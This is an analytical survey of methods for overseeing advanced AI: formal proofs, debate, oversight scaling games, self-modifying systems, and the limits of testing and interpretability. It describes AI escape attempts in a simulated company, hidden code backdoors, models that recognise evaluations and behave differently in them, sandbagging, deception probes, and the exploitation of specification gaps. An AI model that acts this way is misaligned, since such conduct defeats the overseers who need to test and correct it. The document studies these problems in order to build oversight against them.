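Some knowledge has no specification to check it against. A program extracted from a network might recognise cracked pipes in photographs, but nobody has an exact definition of how a cracked pipe looks, so nobody could prove the program correct. Judging whether a letter to the plant's staff is misleading raises the same problem. Extracted code also handles only the tasks it was written for. A program that could deal with any new emergency at the plant would itself be a powerful AI system, and about as hard to specify as the network it replaced. Tegmark answers that people can get much of what they want, including cures for diseases, from controllable tools.

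### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A proof cannot correct an error in the specification. Ye and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a bank ledger. One specification requires that a new account start with a balance of zero. A program that first deleted every other account would satisfy this specification, and its proof would be valid. To rule that program out, someone has to think to require that the other balances stay the same.

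Errors of this kind are common. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified-code benchmarks in Lean, also found faulty entries, and AI systems solved more of the tasks after the auditors corrected them.

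Machines can catch some of these errors. In Vero, an agent may submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradict one another. Such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. However, the ledger specification is consistent, so no such proof would reveal that it is too weak. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot establish that a specification is correct or complete, and they reviewed all the specifications by hand.

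A gap in the specification matters more when the system writing the program is very capable. In five of Vero's test runs, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. It could do this because the specifications did not require speed, and the change was harmless. A superintelligent system trying to cause damage could exploit a similar gap by looking for a program that meets every written requirement but does serious harm that nobody thought to forbid.

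An experiment by Koomullil gives a rough idea of how large such gaps can be. A Lean-based gate checked each file operation proposed by an AI agent against written conditions. It blocked 67% of the injected unsafe operations and no legitimate ones, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe ones. The other unsafe operations got past the gate because the written conditions did not cover them, even though the checking was sound. This was a small test by one author at a company, but the failure is typical.

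### Debate between AI systems

Many of the questions people would ask a superintelligent system, such as whether a town should build a second reservoir, have no formal specification. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that people or weaker AI systems can use to judge the work of a more capable one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best-known methods in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposing answers in front of a judge, and developers train both to win. Proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

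The theoretical case for debate is that a judge can settle a huge dispute by examining one small part of it. Suppose a debater claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends in "yes", and the judge has no time to run it. The debater has to write down the computer's state at the halfway point. If the claim is false, at least one half contains an error, and the opponent says which. The debater then writes down the state in the middle of that half, and they keep halving in this way. A trillion is about $2^{40}$, so after 40 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it.

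Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with polynomial time can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if they take exponentially many steps. A judge with only one adviser, who hands over evidence for an answer, can handle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class.

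Under the theorem, the judge needs little computing power, but the debaters need a great deal. In the example, they have to know the result of all trillion steps, and no real system could play perfectly on the hardest problems in PSPACE. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras improved on this with a form of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

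Debate has a more serious problem with arguments that nobody can replay step by step. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of "obfuscated arguments". An honest debater may know that the conclusion of such an argument is false and still be unable to find the faulty step.

For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes that neither debater can find. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. A judge who sees the honest debater challenge a true claim may conclude that the whole argument is sound. In this case the honest debater could show the judge the quick test, but many questions have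 no such shortcut.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these claims and argue that its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until the judge can decide.

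In the example, the estimator can consistently give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor and still maintain that the number is not prime, because one range in 1,000 does contain a factor. To show that an estimate is wrong, the dishonest prover would have to identify that range, and it can't find the factor either.

The 2025 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. The main one is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims make little difference to the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all be true is not stable, because even if each step is 99.9% certain, the conclusion is only 37% certain. An argument from several separate kinds of evidence can be stable, because the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Nobody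 knows how many important questions have stable arguments. The proof also assumes that the judge gets the simplest claims right and that the debaters have learned to debate well, but training might not produce such debaters.

Debate has helped judges in experiments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. However, the debaters had an advantage because they could read the story, and software confirmed their quotations for the judge. A superintelligent debater would reason better than the judge, who would have no such tool for checking its reasoning.

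### Four games between guards and escape artists

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini". From the results, they gave each model one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A Guard rated $E_G$ beats a Houdini rated $E_H$ with probability

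$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard whose rating is 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise steadily with general ability, then level off. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. They used lines fitted to the results of four other games to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the first Guard's.

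| Game | What the Guard does | Whose skill rises with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one enemy among them | Both, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The Guard's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program | Both, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
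| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Mostly the Guard's | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no better than chance.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. To see when this helps, suppose that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, that the final system is 500 points above the first Guard, and that a Guard has an advantage of $A$ points over an equally able Houdini. If the chain has $n$ equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

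$$\left(1 + 10^{(500/n \,-\, A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Guard's advantage at equal ability (points) | Success with one step | Best number of steps | Success with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 200 | 15% | 2 | 18% |
| 800 | 85% | 3 | 93% |

A chain of overseers helps only if the task already favours the checker. If the two sides are evenly matched, each extra step adds another chance to fail. The formula also assumes that a system that passes one check will be an honest checker in the next.

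The games are much simpler than real oversight, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. They told the Houdinis to deceive, whereas a system that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the escape succeeded, and describing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and would often have been obvious to people. Stronger models won more often at Backdoor Code because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. The estimates for large gaps are extrapolations from models of 2025 or earlier, and they assume that the steps in a chain are independent.

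The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for a superintelligent system. The comparison between tasks is more useful, and it suggests choosing tasks that give the checker a large advantage. In Backdoor Code, for example, the Houdini could be required to prove that its program gives the right output for every input. A backdoor in that game has to produce a wrong output for some input, so a program with a valid proof cannot contain one. The Guard would then only have to check the proof, which a few hundred lines of code with no general ability could do.

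### Which tasks people can check

The gap in ability matters least when an answer comes with a formal proof and people can write a complete specification. Mathematics and a growing range of software meet both conditions. At the water plant, a superintelligent system could write a new pump controller and prove that, under the engineers' model of the plant, the controller keeps the tank below its limit. The engineers' part of the work would be no harder if the system were ten times more capable.

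Debate might extend checking to questions that break down into parts a person can judge. For example, the case for a second reservoir depends on rainfall records, population forecasts and building costs, and two debaters could trace each disagreement to a measurement or a document. This could help the town make better decisions, but it isn't a guarantee, because nobody has shown that the theorems' assumptions hold for such questions, and the experiments involve much smaller gaps in ability.

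No known method lets a weaker checker rule out deception in advice that people cannot break down in this way, or whose effects appear only years later. A developer who needs a guarantee would have to limit the system to tasks with checkable answers.

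## Does a guarantee survive when the system changes or works with others?

A certificate is evidence about one version of a program under one set of assumptions. Suppose the engineers at the water plant prove that a pump controller never overfills the tank, and then change a line of its code. The proof still holds for the old code but doesn't cover the new code. They can also lose the guarantee without changing the code, for example by installing a stronger pump when the proof relied on the old pump's maximum flow. AI systems change in both ways. Developers retrain them, give them new tools and connect them to other systems, and an agent that can write software may be able to rewrite its own code.

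### Predicting whether the next version will be safe

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. He represents self-modification as a function $\Phi$ that takes a program $x$ and returns the next version, $\Phi(x)$. No algorithm can determine for every $x$ whether $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ have the same safety status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. This result assumes that $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, that its effect depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written, and that one further technical condition holds. The proof applies Rice's theorem to a new property, because keeping the same safety status under $\Phi$ is a property of a program's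 behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

He then draws two stronger conclusions. One is that no algorithm can determine whether a system already known to be safe will stay safe after its next change. This doesn't follow, because the theorem covers all programs, including those that were never safe. In Gumbau Mezquita's own example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification makes it stop answering every input except 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is right about all of them.

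Other modifications do make the problem undecidable. Suppose a program is "safe" if it finishes its first task, and each update makes it treat its first task the way it now treats its second. Knowing that the program finishes its first task doesn't show whether it finishes its second, and therefore whether it will still be safe after an update. An algorithm that could determine this for every program would solve the halting problem.

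His other conclusion is that only "narrow" systems, whose behaviour has stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate. But the lack of a general algorithm doesn't mean that no particular system has a proof. The plant's system could rewrite its pumping schedule every night forever, while a fixed final step discards any command that could take the tank over its limit. One proof about that step would cover every version, even though the system's behaviour never stops changing. The word "narrow" is also misleading, because this definition would include a superintelligent system that nobody retrains and that cannot rewrite itself, however capable it was.

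Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem no longer applies if designers restrict a system to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though he expects the system to lose some capacity for self-improvement. He also points out that if a new version starts work before the verifier has finished, nobody knows in the meantime whether it is safe. Operators can avoid this risk by keeping the old version running until the verifier finishes, but they then have to wait for every improvement.

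### Who checks the supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI system watch the first, and a third watch the second, starts a chain that never ends, because the top level always lacks a certificate. A supervisor that checks only a fixed set of situations will miss a change that affects some other situation. A supervisor that can represent everything the system might do has to be about as expressive as the system, and if it also modifies itself, nobody can tell in general whether it will remain a good supervisor.

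This is a fair objection to relying on AI monitors that judge behaviour and keep learning, since someone has to recheck each monitor after retraining. It is much weaker against a supervisor that checks proofs. Lean's kernel is far less capable than the systems whose proofs it checks, but a proof can cover every situation at once, and the kernel doesn't modify itself. The chain of supervisors can therefore end at a small program that people can inspect, provided that someone can state the safety property exactly.

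### Changes that arrive with a proof

A developer can therefore let a system change itself and still keep a guarantee. The gatekeeper admits a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe and will leave the gatekeeper in place. If the original version is safe, every later version is too, because each one has to pass the same check.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working example, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose behaviour users can change. Each change must come with a Lean proof that existing programs will still give the same results. The interpreter accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. Users can also change the gatekeeper's policy, but only through another gatekeeper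 one level up. The policy in this example protects old behaviour without limiting what new features do, so the water plant would need a different one.

But the gatekeeper also rejects some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) extend the self-referential argument about safe programs to improvements. They prove that no gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. A gatekeeper that requires proofs never accepts a change for the worse, as long as the proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many improvements.

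Replacing the proofs with tests creates a different problem over many updates. Moser and colleagues describe a system that can complete, say, ten tasks, but too slowly to pass any test within the time limit. Each update makes one task fast enough to pass and breaks another. After five updates, all approved by the gatekeeper, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, but the system can complete only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

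### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that can rewrite all of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It starts with a program for acting in the world and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what its designers know about the surroundings, and a utility function $u$ that measures success. The search continues until it finds a particular rewrite and a proof that

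$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

The machine then carries out the rewrite. It often doesn't need to calculate either side. If a rewrite would double the speed of one part of the proof search and take almost no time to install, proving that it is worthwhile may be easy.

The option to keep searching includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful, either at all or with the time and memory it has.

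The theorem's guarantee covers the utility function, not any separate limits. If $u$ rewards cheap electricity and gives no weight to floods, the machine may delete a safety check as soon as it proves that this saves money. It may also flood the plant if its axioms are consistent but leave out the old pipe.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A machine that rewrites itself must decide in advance whether to rely on proofs that the new version will find. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that this is surprisingly difficult. They call agents "tiling" if they would approve the construction of very similar agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

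The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let $\Box S$ stand for "$T$ proves $S$". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box S \rightarrow S), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } S.$$

Suppose a controller takes an action only when its axioms, $T$, prove that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor with the same rule and axioms. The controller cannot foresee which proofs the successor will find, so it needs to prove in $T$, for every action $a$, that if $T$ proves "$a$ is safe", then $a$ is safe. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. So if $T$ never proves that a dangerous action is safe, the controller cannot approve its successor this way, even if the successor is an exact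 copy. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

This limits what the controller can prove about later proofs, but it doesn't make the successor unsafe. People who believe that $T$ proves only true statements can conclude that any action it proves safe is in fact safe. Likewise, the gatekeeper in the previous design never has to prove that its own proof system is sound, because the people who installed it assume that. The controller also avoids the obstacle if it can prove a property of the successor's code directly, for instance that the code never sends a certain command.

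Researchers have found several partial solutions for agents that must judge their successors themselves:

- *Compare failures.* In *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, an agent accepts a successor only if Peano arithmetic proves that the successor cannot fail in fewer steps than the agent itself. The agent cannot fail in one step, by construction. If Peano arithmetic is sound, neither can the successor, so the agent cannot fail in two steps, and so on without end. An exact copy passes easily.
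- *Restrict what can change.* *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor only prove theorems and not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean fixing some parts of its code.
- *Aim lower.* *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* discusses agents that can always approve successors like themselves. Provable results of this kind cover agents that accept any good enough plan, or that only improve on a fallback plan, but not agents that seek the best one.
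- *Change the logic.* *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about themselves, and offers two that avoid the obstacle.
- *Use probabilities.* Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected utility have no reason to modify themselves.

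Demski and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover little. One proof assumes the agent chooses its behaviour for every possible situation in a single calculation, which no powerful system could do. Another relies on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. They say that such theorems have a long way to go before they provide significant practical advice.

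None of these solutions applies directly to a trained neural network, because it doesn't choose its actions by proving theorems or calculating exact expected utilities. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Schmidhuber's optimality theorem to a self-improvement scheme, but only by adding an external axiom system and utility function. Nobody has such axioms for a large network's behaviour in the world. A gatekeeper outside the network is more practical, because it needs a proof about what the network may do, not how it reasons.

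### Two valid certificates that fail together

Großmann's view that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole also holds for certificates. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) gives a small example. An AI agent may approve a payment if the payment's risk score is within a limit, which is 0.60 for a score from a credit check and 0.52 for one from a sanctions screening. The agent's record shows a score of 0.46, labelled as a credit check, but that label might be out of date and the true score might be up to 0.10 higher.

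| | Score is 0.46 | Score is really 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit check (limit 0.60) | Safe | Safe |
| Sanctions screening (limit 0.52) | Safe | Unsafe |

One certificate covers errors in the score if the label is right, and another covers errors in the label if the score is right. Both certificates are valid, but the payment is unsafe if the score and label are both wrong. With these numbers, the same is true for any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50.

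Delattre and colleagues solve this with a monitor that tests the worst possible score for every label that could be correct, so it would send this payment to a person. In their settings, there were only 8 to 18 possible labels if at most one of a record's categories was wrong. The number grows quickly if more things can go wrong at once. Ten independent yes-or-no faults have 1,024 combinations.

Systems that are each proven safe alone can still break a limit together. Suppose a tank has room for 50 litres, and two controllers each have a proof that they will add at most 30. Together they can add 60. The engineers could limit each controller to 25 litres and prove that it stays within that limit, but this requires someone to know about both controllers and to divide the 50 litres between them before either starts.

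### Teams of AI agents

Dividing a task among agents can also change how they behave. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Claude models. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that divided up the work. The researchers ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that was fatal if missed. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. In another task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles. Its goals of limiting misinformation and attracting views also conflicted. The table shows how much worse the teams did on safety, in percentage points.

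| Model | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing the model alone or by testing a team on the other task.

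Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own part of the program, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice harmful results or to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference shrank to 4 points. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

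Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with permission to change any file. This brought teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task, it brought teams to within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

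The study covers models from one company and tasks that forced a choice between safety and another goal. The results show that good behaviour in tests may not carry over to a team, but they don't show that a proof would fail, because none of the agents had a certificate. A proof about the finished sepsis program would hold no matter who wrote it, so developers can check what a team produces instead of relying on how each member behaves on its own. If a team acts directly on the world, there is no finished product to check, so its actions have to pass through a shared gatekeeper.

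### What to certify again, and when

A guarantee survives some changes, but others require new work. The barrier-function proof for the small tank holds no matter who or what chooses the commands, so the plant's operators can retrain or replace the AI system behind that gatekeeper as often as they like.

| What changes | What needs a new check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Code or network weights that the proof describes | The new version | Before it replaces the old one |
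| The system gets a new tool or connection | The world model, and every proof that assumed the system could not act in this way | Before operators connect it |
| Another system starts to share the work | The two together, including how they divide any common limit | Before they share a tank, a budget or a network |
| The specification or the gatekeeper | Every certificate that relies on it | Before the change, with approval from outside the system |
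| The surroundings | The assumptions of the proof | On a fixed schedule, and whenever a monitor finds a mismatch |

A system can then safely improve only as fast as someone can finish these checks. AI systems may soon find the proofs in minutes, but inspecting pipes and confirming that a test network is isolated take longer.

The hardest case is a superintelligent system that has to deal with other systems that its operators do not control and cannot inspect. The operators cannot certify the combination, because they don't know what the other systems are or when their owners will change them. A proof of safety would have to hold for anything those systems might do, and a system that meets that condition may have to refuse most dealings with them.

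## Can testing replace proof?

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, the obvious alternative is to run it many times and count the failures. This is how people come to trust most machines. A pump controller that has run for ten years without an overflow is probably safer than a new one, and we don't need a world model to understand why. To work out how much safer, we can use a calculation that engineers applied to aircraft software more than thirty years ago.

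### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose every trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If the tester sees no failures, any value of $p$ that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely is implausible. The largest value that survives is the one for which

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

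By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$, which is 1% for 300 trials and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) notes that American aviation guidance sets a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Showing by testing alone that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without a failure. One test rig would need 342,000 years, and 10,000 rigs running at once would need 34 years.

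Two papers from 1993 drew the consequences for software. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish rates this low. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached much the same view in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who knows nothing else about a system, and has watched it run for $t$ hours without a failure, should give it only about even odds of running for another $t$ hours. If all failure rates $\lambda$ seem equally plausible at first, the chance of surviving another $s$ hours is

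$$\int_0^\infty t\,e^{-\lambda t}\,e^{-\lambda s}\,d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s},$$

which is one half when $s = t$. On this reasoning, a year without an overflow at the water plant gives even odds of a second one.

Adding a backup doesn't solve the problem. If two programs each failed in one hour out of 30,000 and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each program would take only about 90,000 hours without a failure. But the programs may share a mistake, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming their independence takes as much testing as the original target did. The same applies to an AI system and an AI monitor trained on similar data.

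AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because software is easy to copy. A million copies running in parallel would complete three billion hours of testing in 125 days. Running enough hours may therefore be feasible for an AI system, but making those hours resemble real use is harder.

### How prior knowledge reduces the burden

The rule of three ignores everything the engineers know about how the system works. Suppose they have a proof that the controller never overfills the tank, and are 99% sure that its assumptions hold at the real plant. In the remaining 1% of cases, the controller fails at some unknown rate $\lambda$ per hour. After $t$ clean hours, the failure rate they should expect is roughly

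$$0.01 \times \lambda e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A large failure rate $\lambda$ would probably have caused a failure already, and a small one does little harm. The worst case is in between, at $\lambda = 1/t$, where the expected rate is $0.01/(et)$. This falls below one in a billion once $t$ reaches 3.7 million hours, about 1/800 of the testing the rule of three requires, although the result is an expected rate and not a 95% bound.

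| Confidence beforehand that the controller cannot fail | Clean hours needed for an expected rate below one in a billion |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |
| 99.9% | 370,000 |

A thousand test rigs could supply 3.7 million hours in about five months. Tests and proofs therefore work well together, provided the tests stress the doubtful assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini warned, however, that anyone who wants a very strong conclusion from a feasible amount of testing must already hold a very strong belief about the system and be able to justify it. Engineers can justify such a belief about a short program they have proved correct, but nobody has comparable grounds for 99% confidence in a large neural network.

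### When real use differs from the tests

The calculations so far assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet. Suppose instead that a fraction $u$ of real situations are of a kind that the testers never tried. The system might fail in all of them, so the most that the tests can show is

$$p_{\text{real use}} \le \frac{3}{n} + u.$$

If $u$ is 1%, the bound is still 1% after a trillion clean tests. Three billion simulated hours of dry weather at the water plant would not show what happens in a flood. People want a superintelligent system largely for problems that nobody has solved before, so $u$ could be large.

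Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance about a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited. He therefore treats the aviation figure only as an analogy. A failure rate requires a clear definition of failure, past data for comparison and conditions that stay roughly the same, and he thinks alignment has none of these.

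In Anthropic's search for more security incidents, the incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts one counts. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. According to Anthropic, a first automated scan had picked out 9.2 million of those transcripts for signs of internet access, and four in 9.2 million is one in 2.3 million. Neither figure measures how often a model breaks into real systems when it has the chance, because it had no chance to do so in most of the transcripts.

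### Systems that recognise a test

If a valve closes properly 3,000 times in a row in the workshop, an engineer can be 95% confident that it will fail less than once in a thousand times at the plant, provided conditions are similar. A language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, so it may behave differently in the two.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Each model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, compared with 92% for a group of people. Much more capable models have come out since, so the 83% figure is probably out of date.

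Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowledge of testing can make a model look safer than it is.

### Two systems with the same test results

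How much could perfect test results show about such a model? Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two systems. One follows the safety rules everywhere. The other follows them in every situation that the testers can produce, but not in some others. The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The testers see behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
2. A system's behaviour may depend on cues that go along with testing.
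3. Two systems exist that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

In each tested situation, the two systems are equally likely to choose any given action. They are therefore equally likely to produce any given test record, so no method of analyzing the records can tell them apart better than guessing, even with more tests of the same kind.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption. It would hold even for two systems that could not recognise a test, because finite tests never cover everything. Recognition matters because it defeats the usual remedy, which is to draw test cases at random from real use. If a system misbehaves in 1% of real cases whether or not it is being tested, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing it. No number of tests will expose a system that misbehaves only when it is not being tested.

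Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with an agent that crosses a grid containing lava. The testers use 1,000 layouts, all with visible guardrails around a bridge. One possible agent takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. It passes every test, so the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.3%. In real use, half the layouts have no guardrails, and in those the agent goes through the lava.

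An agent can behave this way without a hidden motive. Another agent in the example learned to steer by the guardrails and gets lost without them. Santos-Grueiro notes that testers cannot tell from the results whether they are seeing this kind of fragility or a strategy, though the two would need different repairs.

Making tests more realistic does help. Let $V$ be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro shows that

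$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z; R)},$$

where $I(Z; R)$ measures how much information the system's surroundings, $Z$, carry about whether it is in a test or in real use, $R$. If they carry none, the system cannot behave differently in tests. A related bound is easier to interpret. If half of all cases are tests and the best possible guesser is right with probability $a$, then $V$ is at most $2a - 1$. With a guesser that is right 55% of the time, the behaviour could still differ in a tenth of cases. To keep the difference below one in a billion, the guesser would have to be right no more than 50.00000005% of the time, and nobody could confirm that without an enormous number of trials.

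To show that such systems can exist, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary training on examples to make a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, comply when a prompt was explicitly part of an evaluation and behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. This proves that conditional compliance is possible, but it doesn't show that developers produce it by accident. Testing is still useful despite the theorem, because a failed test is conclusive evidence that something is wrong and a passed test rules out every system that would have failed it.

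### Evidence from inside the model

The two systems in the theorem must differ somewhere in their code or weights, so inspecting them could in principle tell them apart. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is computing from its internal activity.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested whether linear probes can detect deception by a language model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network, with the weights chosen here so that the sum is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. They trained probes on simple examples of both kinds of answer from Llama-3.3-70B, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary, unrelated conversations raised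 a false alarm, the probe detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers.

That is impressive for such a simple tool, and it shows that a model's internal activity can carry information about deception. But if only one answer in a million were deceptive, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million answers and would probably catch the deceptive one. The researchers judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

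The study also measured success on deception that the researchers had set up and could label. Nobody has a labelled collection of deceptive answers from a superintelligent system, and its internal activity might differ from that of the models tested. If a probe detects no deception, the model may be honest, or the probe may be unable to detect its form of deception. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to lasting alignment rather than a superficial habit or something specific to tests. In 2026, interpretability can sometimes reveal that a model has a problem, so it usefully supplements behavioural tests, but it cannot yet certify that a large model has none.

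### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers already have to rely on evidence of this kind when deciding whether to use powerful models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In February the company had rated that risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

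The argument consists of eight claims. These six carry most of it:

| Possible problem | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without anyone noticing | Unlikely |
| Misalignment that Anthropic knows about does harm | Expected harm is low |
| A model has severe misalignment in every setting, and nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| A model has severe misalignment in some settings only, and nobody has noticed | Expected harm is low |
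| Known or setting-dependent misalignment leads towards a catastrophe | Mitigation is likely |
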